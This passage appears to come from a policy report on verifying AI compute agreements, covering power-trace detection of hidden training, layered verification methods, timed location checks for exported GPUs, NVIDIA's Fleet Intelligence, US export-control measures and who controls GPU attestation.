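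Rerunning the declared jobs helps inspectors detect omitted work, because they can measure how much electricity each job draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites related work in which rerunning jobs sharply lowered the upper limit on how much computing an operator could hide.

The other approach is to look at the pattern of the power draw, which depends on what the chip is doing. A GPU can report its own power use and temperature, but the operator controls the software that reads those values and could replay a recording from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped an external probe around the power cable of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and trained a program to sort them into training,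 inference and non-AI work. The program was 97% accurate on models left out of its training data. It could distinguish training because the power dips briefly at the end of each step, when the chip waits on its memory during the update to the model's weights.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector developed using the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. It caught the fourth, diluted LoRA, between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Diluted LoRA trains only a small add-on to the model and mixes the updates with long stretches of inference. An extra rule that checked for the dip raised the detection rate for this disguise to at least 98%.

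The four disguises reduce training speed by 28% to 69%, which in itself limits how much training an operator could hide. An operator who had to use them would get only 0.8 to 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations of useful training from the example site's remainder, instead of 2.6 × 10²⁴.

An accuracy of 97% is still too low to rely on any single reading. If the errors were spread evenly over 50,000 chips, the program would misjudge 1,500 of them in any five-second window. Repeated readings would remove random errors, but not errors that recur whenever a chip runs a particular workload.

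Kimpson tried the reverse approach, again on one H200. The monitor learned only what the declared work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of training. The declared work was one small model reading prompts, writing replies or sitting idle. In a test, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, among periods of inference. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 began.

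The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. On 50,000 chips, that rate would mean about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for most of that time and spent only about 28 minutes on inference, which is too little to rule out six false alarms an hour on each busy chip. Inspectors would probably have to ignore single alarms and respond only when hundreds of connected chips raised them together. That approach would still work for violations on the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind.

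Recording the declared work is the weak point, because it happens on the operator's chips. If inspectors accidentally leave out a type of work, they usually find out quickly. A monitor set up without recordings of an idle chip was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. But an operator can deliberately corrupt the recordings without being noticed. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from about half an hour of recordings, and found that adding a minute and a half of training to them completely hid the best-disguised training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work and still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with undisguised training would wrongly conclude that it worked. The recordings also have to span several days, because a monitor set up from a single day's recordings flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

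When the chip ran undeclared non-AI jobs, Kimpson's monitor, which looks for anything undeclared, was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while a program that had learned from examples to detect AI training raised no alarm. A site that runs weather models would therefore benefit from having both. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor gives inspectors a reason to ask the operator for an explanation, as an anomaly does in a nuclear inspection, but it doesn't prove a violation. An operator that serves dozens of models to millions of users would also have far more declared work to record than Kimpson did.

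At a site with 50,000 GPUs, putting a probe on each one would mean protecting 50,000 probes from tampering. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines using one power meter for the whole site instead. In a large training run, the GPUs repeat the same step in unison, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm, which the method tracks as it drifts. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

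Wildly varying the amount of work in each step was the only one of eight ways to hide training that worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, hiding this way also took roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. These results are encouraging for such a cheap instrument, but they come from a simulation, and a run on 5% of a real site's chips would leave a much fainter rhythm than one that filled the site.

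### Six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the methods for verifying an agreement into six layers. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that together the layers would compensate for one another's failures.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the jobs they run | Basic versions in use, but not secure enough against a state | One side may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
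| Network taps | Devices compare traffic with the declared work | Parts on sale, site gateway only simulated | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Re-execution checks the declared jobs, and power data check the total | Tests on single GPUs and simulated sites | Needs sensors and mutually trusted clusters that somebody has yet to build |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
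| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Could start with little preparation | Some people lie well, and lie-detection technology is open to abuse |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | In use for other purposes, and a state can act alone | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The technical layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Taps and sensors both depend on guards who control the building and on re-execution in a mutually trusted cluster, so an operator who bribed the guards or got control of the cluster could defeat both. The last three layers fail for other reasons, so they add more assurance than one might expect from low-tech methods.

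Interviews and whistleblowers are also well suited to finding omissions. An engineer who schedules jobs may know that 2,500 chips are missing from the records and which hall they are in. Interviewers could ask several engineers separately what ran on a given night and compare their answers with the declared jobs. If 50 people knew about a hidden run and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. But the chances aren't independent when a state picks the 50 for their loyalty and threatens their families. A programme therefore has to protect its informants from the state, which Baker and colleagues count among the problems it must solve.

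A state whose intelligence about a hidden run came from an informant may be unable to show its allies the evidence without exposing the informant, so they would have to take its word. The state could still use the information to decide where its own inspectors should look.

The technical layers are unlikely to be ready soon. Both probe studies used an H200 hosted by Amodo Design, which offers GPUs fitted with sensors for security research, and neither ran at a working data centre. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people spent several days planning verification for future AI treaties. According to Cankaya, agreement on what to build is only now emerging.

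In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today". David is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for the research, so the judgement carries little weight by itself. But Baker and colleagues also expected operators to be able to get around the technical layers until much more research was done, and tests on single GPUs don't change that. According to the survey, if states agreed to stop training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that the centres stayed off. With better tools, states could switch them back on for permitted work.

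## Can a verifier tell where the chips are?

Compute accounting starts from a count of the chips at a site, so it goes wrong if some of them have been moved. Smuggling is the more immediate reason to check where chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Because of this trade, location is the first claim about AI chips that outsiders are starting to check across many foreign providers.

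### Timing a signed reply

GPS would be the obvious way to locate a chip, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives two reasons against it. Satellite signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, and an operator can fake them. The usual proposal is to time a message instead:

1. The verifier sets up a landmark server at a location it knows.
2. The landmark sends the chip a nonce.
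3. The chip signs the nonce with its own key and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the round trip took.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the signal travels through optical fibre, a reply after 1 millisecond comes from a chip at most 100 km away. Radio waves in air cover about 300 km in a millisecond, so a verifier who suspects that the operator has built a radio link should allow for a chip up to 150 km away.

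The method works because an operator can add delay but can't remove it, since the chip can't sign a nonce that hasn't arrived yet. Ordinary unsigned pings don't have this protection. According to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), an attacker can make them look either faster or slower, and can use both to fake a location to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen place.

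A timed reply can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but never that it is far from one. Suppose a company says that its GPUs are in Johor, at the southern tip of Malaysia. If they answer a landmark in Johor within a millisecond, they aren't in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, they could be up to 3,000 km away, which is far enough to be in Hong Kong, although an honest company with a poor connection might be just as slow. A slow reply to a landmark in Hong Kong wouldn't settle the matter, because the chip could be in Malaysia or somebody in Hong Kong could have delayed the reply.

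With several landmarks, each reply gives a circle, and the chip must be inside all of them. A cheating operator can add delay, but this only makes the circles bigger and the location less precise. As long as the key stays in the chip, the operator can't make the verifier rule out the chip's true location.

The time the chip takes to sign also increases the maximum distance that the verifier calculates. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for a full attestation, which would add 116,000 km, nearly three times the Earth's circumference. The timed exchange therefore has to be much shorter than an ordinary attestation. The verifier can subtract the minimum time that a chip of that model needs to sign, but if it subtracts one millisecond too many, it may place the chip up to 100 km too close.

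News coverage often gives the accuracy as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) took that figure from Tech Times, which attributed it to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET was assessing timed checks in general, not measuring any company's product. By the formula above, 20 miles corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, which would need a landmark close to every data centre. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, gives a looser figure of about 50 miles. Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the water, or one data centre from its neighbour.

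The location check fails if the operator extracts a GPU's signing key, because a small computer in Johor can then use the key to answer the landmark while the GPU runs in Shanghai. If the verifier keeps a register of devices, the operator would have to extract the key from every chip it moved, as with other forged evidence.

It is easier for smugglers not to answer a timed check at all. A chip that has stopped answering may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a new firewall. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, therefore treats timed checks as a source of leads for physical inspections. It compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judges the combination of timed checks and inspections the most robust and feasible. Inspections alone would become expensive as the number of chips grows. The report also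 recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times. Otherwise, the record is lost when a shell company disappears.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has built software that could help a verifier locate chips. It estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA-run servers, according to a December 2025 Reuters report recounted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. NVIDIA now offers the software for free as Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data-centre GPUs.

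The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent sends data to the company's cloud service about the server, the GPUs and the connections between them, including power use, temperature, utilisation and errors. The agent can't change the server's settings, and its source code is public. It also runs attestation on the GPUs once a day or on demand.

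Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on the last two. Hopper's H100 and H200 can produce signed reports, so the restriction comes from the tool, not the hardware. Without a signature, the reported location of an H100 is only as reliable as the software on the operator's server. Even for newer chips, a daily integrity check doesn't prove location unless the chip also signs the message that the verifier times. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), NVIDIA hasn't specified how it will verify location during audits.

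On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. The tool will let them verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA also said it would keep checking chips in person at customers' sites after delivery. According to Voltgrid News, Reuters described the tool as new tracking technology aimed at stopping illegal diversion.

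The announcement gives no start date and doesn't list which chips the requirement covers. NVIDIA has also disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Earlier in November, Bloomberg had reported a narrower requirement, under which cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. This suggests that NVIDIA could enforce the new requirement by withholding partner status.

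NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs. Nobody outside the company has checked this number, and NVIDIA gives no total to compare it with. For scale, 100,000 is 2.5% of the 4 million H100s in Baker and colleagues' replacement estimate. The true share of NVIDIA's chips is probably lower, since the company has sold many other models.

Reports also differ on what NVIDIA can see. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, writes that the company can see if its chips turn up in regions where they aren't allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays the Bloomberg report, says that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. If the customer chooses whether to share its location, a smuggler can withhold it until an audit.

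### What the law requires in December 2026

No statute obliges NVIDIA to impose this requirement on its customers, so the company could drop it. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make such checks compulsory, is still before Congress.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's remote-access rule | In force since 19 November, open for comment until 19 January | Requires a licence to supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other listed countries |
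| Chip Security Act | Proposed. A House committee passed it in March | Would require a way to detect diversion of exported chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposed. The House passed it in January, but it stalled in the Senate | Would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access |
| Defence authorization bill for 2027 | Proposed. The House and a Senate committee have passed versions | Could carry chip provisions into law |
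| Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds | Company policy, with no start date | Makes NVIDIA's foreign customers install the tool |

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Under the committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the customer's site. Commerce would choose, so the law might not lead to timed checks. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, and that an operator with notice could move chips out or back in before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, and attestation checks have to come at unpredictable times for the same reason.

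The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that chip tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't comment. The company's decision to require a location tool a few weeks later makes his account easier to believe, though such a tool could be feasible and still be wrong by the width of a country.

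Supporters hope to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The chip provisions were still under discussion at the end of November, when Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said that the bill should include restrictions on technology reaching China (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*). If the Chip Security Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

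The Commerce Department's rule is already binding, but it concerns who uses the chips more than where they are. Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. The new rule requires a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", Commerce's measure for chips. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule covers companies from Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US companies.

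Suppliers must ask whether anyone in those countries owns or controls any of a data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre won't answer, the supplier must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. A provider that was already over the limit has 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

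The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share resources or workloads. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in total, without taking any of them over the limit. If it used them all for one job, the centres might count as linked, but no provider would know about the other nine. As in compute accounting, somebody has to compare the providers' records.

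The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export rules, and that the agency had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. NVIDIA says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports legislation to authorise it.

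### Backdoors, telemetry and remote shutdown

China objects that a chip which reports its location to an American company may do other things for that company too. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". NVIDIA denied this in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware" (cited in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*).

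Fleet Intelligence is less open to this charge than a secret feature would be, because customers install it themselves and can read its code, and Jacobs reports that it can't disable a GPU. But only the agent's code is open. Customers can't inspect the GPU's firmware or NVIDIA's servers in the same way, so a state that distrusts NVIDIA has no more reason to trust the chip than before.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring one. A manufacturer could still add one, or a later law could require one. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the method, suggests that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips found in the wrong place. So Beijing's worry about where location checks could lead isn't far-fetched, though nobody has shown that the H20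 contains a kill switch.

Privacy is a stronger objection to Fleet Intelligence than to other location checks. To check location, a landmark needs only a nonce, a signature and a clock. NVIDIA's agent also sends power use and utilisation, and the studies of power traces suggest that sufficiently detailed data of this kind can show whether a chip is training a model. A cloud company might not want its main supplier to know how busy its customers are. NVIDIA says the agent collects only machine data, and that customers can write out a sample to check this.

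Monitoring data can also leak to strangers. In October, the security company Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs on the public internet through NVIDIA monitoring tools that their operators had left open, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Anyone could read the exact models and device identifiers. The CSET paper recommends that, to avoid conflicts of interest, an independent body certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports. Such a body would also have no need for the rest of the data.

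### What a location leaves out

Confirming a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Johor that responds to every check on time may be running work for a hospital in Kuala Lumpur or a laboratory in Beijing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is meaningful only in context, and that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale. The argument about context is right, but the one about scale is weaker, at least in terms of computing, because checking 4 million chips once a day takes only about 46 requests a second. Getting every owner to take part is much harder.

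In-person checks have the same gap. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over suspected chip diversion, which it denies. Tom's Hardware reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said NVIDIA had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. If accurate, the count is good evidence that no chips went missing, but it wouldn't show who had rented them.

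Location also does not show what the chips are running. The verifier still needs the hashes, proofs and re-execution described earlier, and has to apply them at the site. Location makes these checks more useful by confirming which building, or at least which district, inspectors should visit.

The biggest limit is that a scheme covers only the chips enrolled in it. Lava's search, which gives an idea of what is outside, found 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 B300s, which need a US export licence. Lava warned that this doesn't prove smuggling, since traffic can pass through China to hardware elsewhere. A timed, signed reply could have helped to establish where the GPUs were, but only if their owners had agreed to give one. NVIDIA's spokesperson responded that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one per cent. It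 isn't clear what total this refers to, but half a per cent of 4 million chips would be 20,000, enough for a violation on the scale that Baker and colleagues consider.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

To find chips outside the scheme, a verifier has to look for the buildings, the electricity use or the paperwork. How well each method works depends mostly on the size of the installation. Each GPU needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

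| Hidden cluster | Power | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPUs | 7.5 megawatts | Purchase and shipping records |
| 100,000 GPUs | 150 megawatts | Construction, substations, cooling equipment and the grid's own records |

A satellite can photograph a 150-megawatt site during construction, and large cooling plants are hard to disguise. Even underground computers have to release their heat somewhere. But 5,000 GPUs fit into about 625 servers, or some 160 racks, which an ordinary warehouse can hold. From above, the warehouse may look like any other building with large air conditioners on the roof. Satellites also can't tell a data centre full of AI chips from one that stores video.

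Electricity records have a similar weakness. An operator can hide a small cluster's power use by putting it next to a factory that uses far more. If an aluminium smelter draws 500 megawatts, a 7.5-megawatt cluster would raise its bill by 1.5%, less than the smelter's output might vary from month to month. An operator with its own gas generators wouldn't appear in the grid's records, though it would still have to buy gas from a supplier.

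Power data are more useful when the verifier can compare them with a reported chip count. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A site that reports 5,000 GPUs but uses enough electricity for 8,000 would have to explain the difference. It would be just as suspicious if a site reported 8,000 and used only enough electricity for 5,000, since the other 3,000 may have left the country.

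Supply records can reveal even a small cluster, because few companies make advanced AI chips. The calculation is another subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips known to be destroyed

Records of where chips are have to be very accurate. If the records for 4 million chips are 99% complete, 40,000 chips are missing from them, enough for eight hidden clusters of 5,000. To rule out even one such cluster, the verifier would have to account for about 99.9% of the chips. Some of the missing chips will be honest losses, such as broken GPUs that a technician threw away without telling anyone.

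These records have worked best for tracing chips that somebody has already found. After Bloomberg reported Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Searching without such a lead is slower. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of restricted NVIDIA GPUs moving along regional trade routes. At $30,000 each, that is fewer than 450 chips, while the authorities believe billions of dollars' worth have reached Chinese buyers.

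All of this assumes that the chips cross a border and that their maker will share its records. A state that makes its own AI chips can supply a hidden site without meeting either condition. Inspectors would then have to count the chips as they leave the factory. For chips made before the agreement, they would have only the state's own figures and whatever informants and intelligence agencies could add.

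## Who decides today whether the evidence is accepted?

Mostly the chip maker decides. A relying party such as the hospital can always refuse a machine, but by the time it chooses, other companies have already settled which chips are genuine, which firmware is good and which keys are still valid. The authority to accept evidence splits into five powers:

| Power | What its holder decides | Who holds it now |
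|---|---|---|
| Issuing device keys | Which chips count as genuine | The chip maker. AWS for Nitro, and Google for its software TPM |
| Publishing reference values | Which firmware and software count as good | The chip maker for its own firmware and drivers, the cloud for a virtual machine's firmware, the customer for its own image |
| Revoking keys | Which chips and versions stop counting | Usually the chip maker |
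| Running the verifier | Whether the evidence matches | The chip maker, the cloud or the customer |
| Setting the policy | What happens after a pass, a failure or a warning | The customer |

NVIDIA alone issues and revokes the keys for its GPUs and publishes their reference values, and it usually runs the verifier too. It generates the reference values while building each driver and VBIOS, then signs and hosts them. Its network products support only NVIDIA's own attestation certificates (NVIDIA, 2025), so a cloud company or a government can't add a second root of trust. NVIDIA can also revoke a driver or VBIOS, and it tells customers that a revoked version is no longer usable and that they must switch to another.

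A memory repair shows how much customers depend on NVIDIA for reference values. NVIDIA permanently disabled faulty memory channels in some of its Hopper GPUs so that customers could keep the chips. The repair changed the GPUs' measurements, and five driver versions didn't recognise the new values, so genuine GPUs could fail attestation. NVIDIA corrected this in a later driver and suggested that customers show its advisory to their security teams. An outsider couldn't easily have confirmed that the failures were not caused by tampering, so until customers upgraded, they had to take NVIDIA's word or stop using the GPUs.

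### One customer in two clouds

Suppose the hospital rents H100s from both Azure and Google Cloud. Azure's confidential H100 machines have AMD CPUs, according to Microsoft's *Preview* (2023), and the Google machines that CENSUS tested had Intel CPUs.

| Decision | On Azure | On Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Is the CPU genuine? | AMD | Intel |
| Is the GPU genuine? | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Are the GPU's firmware and driver good? | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
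| Is the virtual machine's own firmware good? | Microsoft | Google |
| Are the operating system and application good? | The hospital | The hospital |
| Does the CPU's evidence pass? | Microsoft, or another verifier the hospital chooses | Intel, or a verifier the hospital runs |
| Does the GPU's evidence pass? | NVIDIA's service, or NVIDIA's software on the hospital's machine | The same |
| Does the machine get the key? | The hospital | The hospital |

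Google doesn't appear as a verifier because its own service works only with machines that use AMD's SEV, as Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains. The Linux distributor also influences the decision there, since Secure Boot loads only GPU drivers that the distributor has signed.

Renting from two clouds protects the hospital if one of them fails, but not if NVIDIA makes a mistake. If NVIDIA revoked the driver that the hospital uses, attestation would fail in both clouds on the same day.

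Even if everyone else does their part correctly, the hospital's own decisions can let a machine that fails the checks receive the key. By default, Intel's service returns a signed token even when the evidence fails the customer's policy (Intel, 2025). The token lists which policies matched and which didn't, but a key server that checked only Intel's signature would still send the key to a machine that had failed. Customers can tell Intel to issue a token only if every policy matches, but they have to know about the option. According to Microsoft, a careful key server checks that the result is authentic, current and from an authority it trusts, and that it satisfies the administrator's policy.

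Somebody also has to control who can edit that policy. On Azure, the Attestation Contributor role gives this permission, but people with Owner or Contributor rights over the whole subscription inherit it too, according to Microsoft. If the hospital gave those rights to 40 people in its IT department, any of them could change which machines may read patient records.

Bugs can also lead customers to loosen the policy. Google Cloud warns that GPU attestation might fail because of a mismatch in measurement record 9. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix. Meanwhile, customers have to stop the machine completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside it doesn't help. A hospital that got tired of these restarts might set its key server to ignore record 9, but the server would then also miss any tampering that showed up there.

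### Who runs the verifiers

NVIDIA runs its Remote Attestation Service in a cloud enclave that itself produces evidence. The service collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity with each request, and NVIDIA promises to delete them when it no longer needs them. The service that distributes reference values has the same privacy notice, so a customer that runs NVIDIA's local verifier but downloads reference values from that service doesn't entirely avoid this collection. A hospital may not mind NVIDIA learning which GPU it uses and from which address, but a defence ministry probably would.

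Microsoft runs its verifier, Azure Attestation, in a TEE and applies a policy that the customer writes. AWS builds the check into its key management service, which can refuse to release a key unless a Nitro enclave's measurements match the customer's rule. Customers can also check Nitro evidence themselves against AWS's public root certificate. Intel made its Trust Authority free in June 2025 for customers of Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud, and at that time offered no support to anyone else.

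Customers can also run open-source verifiers. Trustee, from the Confidential Containers project, checks evidence and hands out keys. Veraison, hosted by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, provides components for building a verification service. Both give the customer control of the verifier, but not full independence. In the setup NVIDIA documents, for example, the customer runs Trustee on a trusted machine, and Trustee sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for a verdict.

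| Verifier | Who runs it | What it checks | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA | NVIDIA GPUs | Nothing, since NVIDIA supplies the keys and reference values |
| Azure Attestation | Microsoft | TEEs on Azure | CPU makers' certificates |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google | AMD SEV machines on Google Cloud | Nothing for evidence that Google's software TPM signs |
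| AWS key management service | AWS | Nitro Enclaves | Nothing, since AWS signs the evidence |
| Intel Trust Authority | Intel | Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, with AMD CPUs on Azure in preview | NVIDIA's verdict or its reference and revocation data, and the clouds' reference values |
| Trustee | The customer | Several makes of TEE | NVIDIA's verdict on GPUs, in NVIDIA's setup |
| Veraison | Whoever builds a service with it | Any device for which somebody has written the code | Root keys and reference values from each chip maker |

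A chip maker can shut down a verifier. On 2 April 2025, Intel closed an older attestation service for SGX, including every version of its interface. It had recommended that customers switch to alternatives before then, and the two it names are its own Trust Authority and its software for checking a newer kind of signature. Trust Authority was still in service in June 2026, and Google's verifier was still in service that August.

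Smaller changes can also break a customer's verifier. In August 2025, NVIDIA changed how software logs in to its revocation service, which made the service incompatible with older versions of its attestation tools (NVIDIA, 2025). Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's revocation service both opened to the public in 2023, so their track records are short compared with the life of an arms-control treaty, which may have to last for decades.

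NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the security of its remote service as "highest" and that of the local verifier and Trust Outpost, which customers run themselves, as "high". This ranking is fair if the main danger is that customers will set up their own verifier badly, but it should be reversed if the main danger is NVIDIA itself or a government that can give NVIDIA orders. NVIDIA's comparison also gives the remote service the lowest score for local control.

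### When a company checks itself

Google Cloud recommends its own verifier to customers "if your trust model allows it". That condition matters because Google also manages the software TPM that produces the evidence. The verifier can detect that an intruder has altered a customer's boot loader, but if Google were dishonest, it could falsify the evidence and then accept it.

Microsoft and NVIDIA partly address this by running the verifier in a TEE, which lets a customer ask for evidence about the verifier before relying on its results. But the customer then needs to know what the verifier's code does, and has to trust the maker of the chip it runs on.

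A more obvious remedy is to use another company's verifier. In *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who all worked at Intel or NVIDIA, call Intel's Trust Authority "operator-independent". Intel is independent of the operator in that it doesn't run the cloud, but it makes the CPU it is judging. Its preview for AMD machines on Azure comes closer to real independence because Intel has no reason to protect AMD, though it might have an interest in finding fault with a competitor.

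An independent verifier protects customers from a false verdict on genuine evidence, but it can't detect false evidence backed by the chip maker, which controls the keys. Suppose a government forced NVIDIA to help pass off an ordinary computer as an H100. NVIDIA could issue a device certificate for a key that the computer stores in a file, and the computer would then pass every check, just as it would with a stolen key.

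Whoever publishes the reference values has less power when the software is reproducible, because outsiders can match a hash to source code, as CENSUS did for Intel's quoting enclave. NVIDIA's GPUs seem far from allowing this. NVIDIA's measurements include "signed opaque data", which it describes as proprietary data structures. A verifier can confirm that these match the manifest without learning what they do.

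### What a public log proves

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone, has the best-known public log of server software. Apple announced the design in 2024:

1. Apple hashes each release of the server software and adds the hash to a log that anyone can read.
2. It publishes the software images so that researchers can examine them.
3. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the servers' evidence. It encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the log can read it.

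Transparency logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one root hash is left. Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about

log₂ n hashes

For a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root hash, so anyone who kept an earlier root can demand proof that the new log still contains everything the old one did.

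The log therefore shows that Apple published a hash and can't quietly withdraw it. If the phones check properly, Apple also can't send one person's requests to servers with special software unless it lists that software where researchers might find it. This works only if everyone sees the same log. Apple could show one version to researchers and another to a targeted phone, and nobody would notice unless they compared root hashes.

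The log mainly lets outsiders watch how Apple uses its power to publish reference values. An entry doesn't prove that the software is safe or that anybody has read it. It also doesn't prove that a server is running the software it reports, because Apple designs the chips and issues their keys. According to Apple, an outside observer monitors the company as it inspects the servers and certifies those keys, a check that cloud customers rarely get. But Apple still holds nearly all the authority, and even the phone that acts as verifier runs Apple's software.

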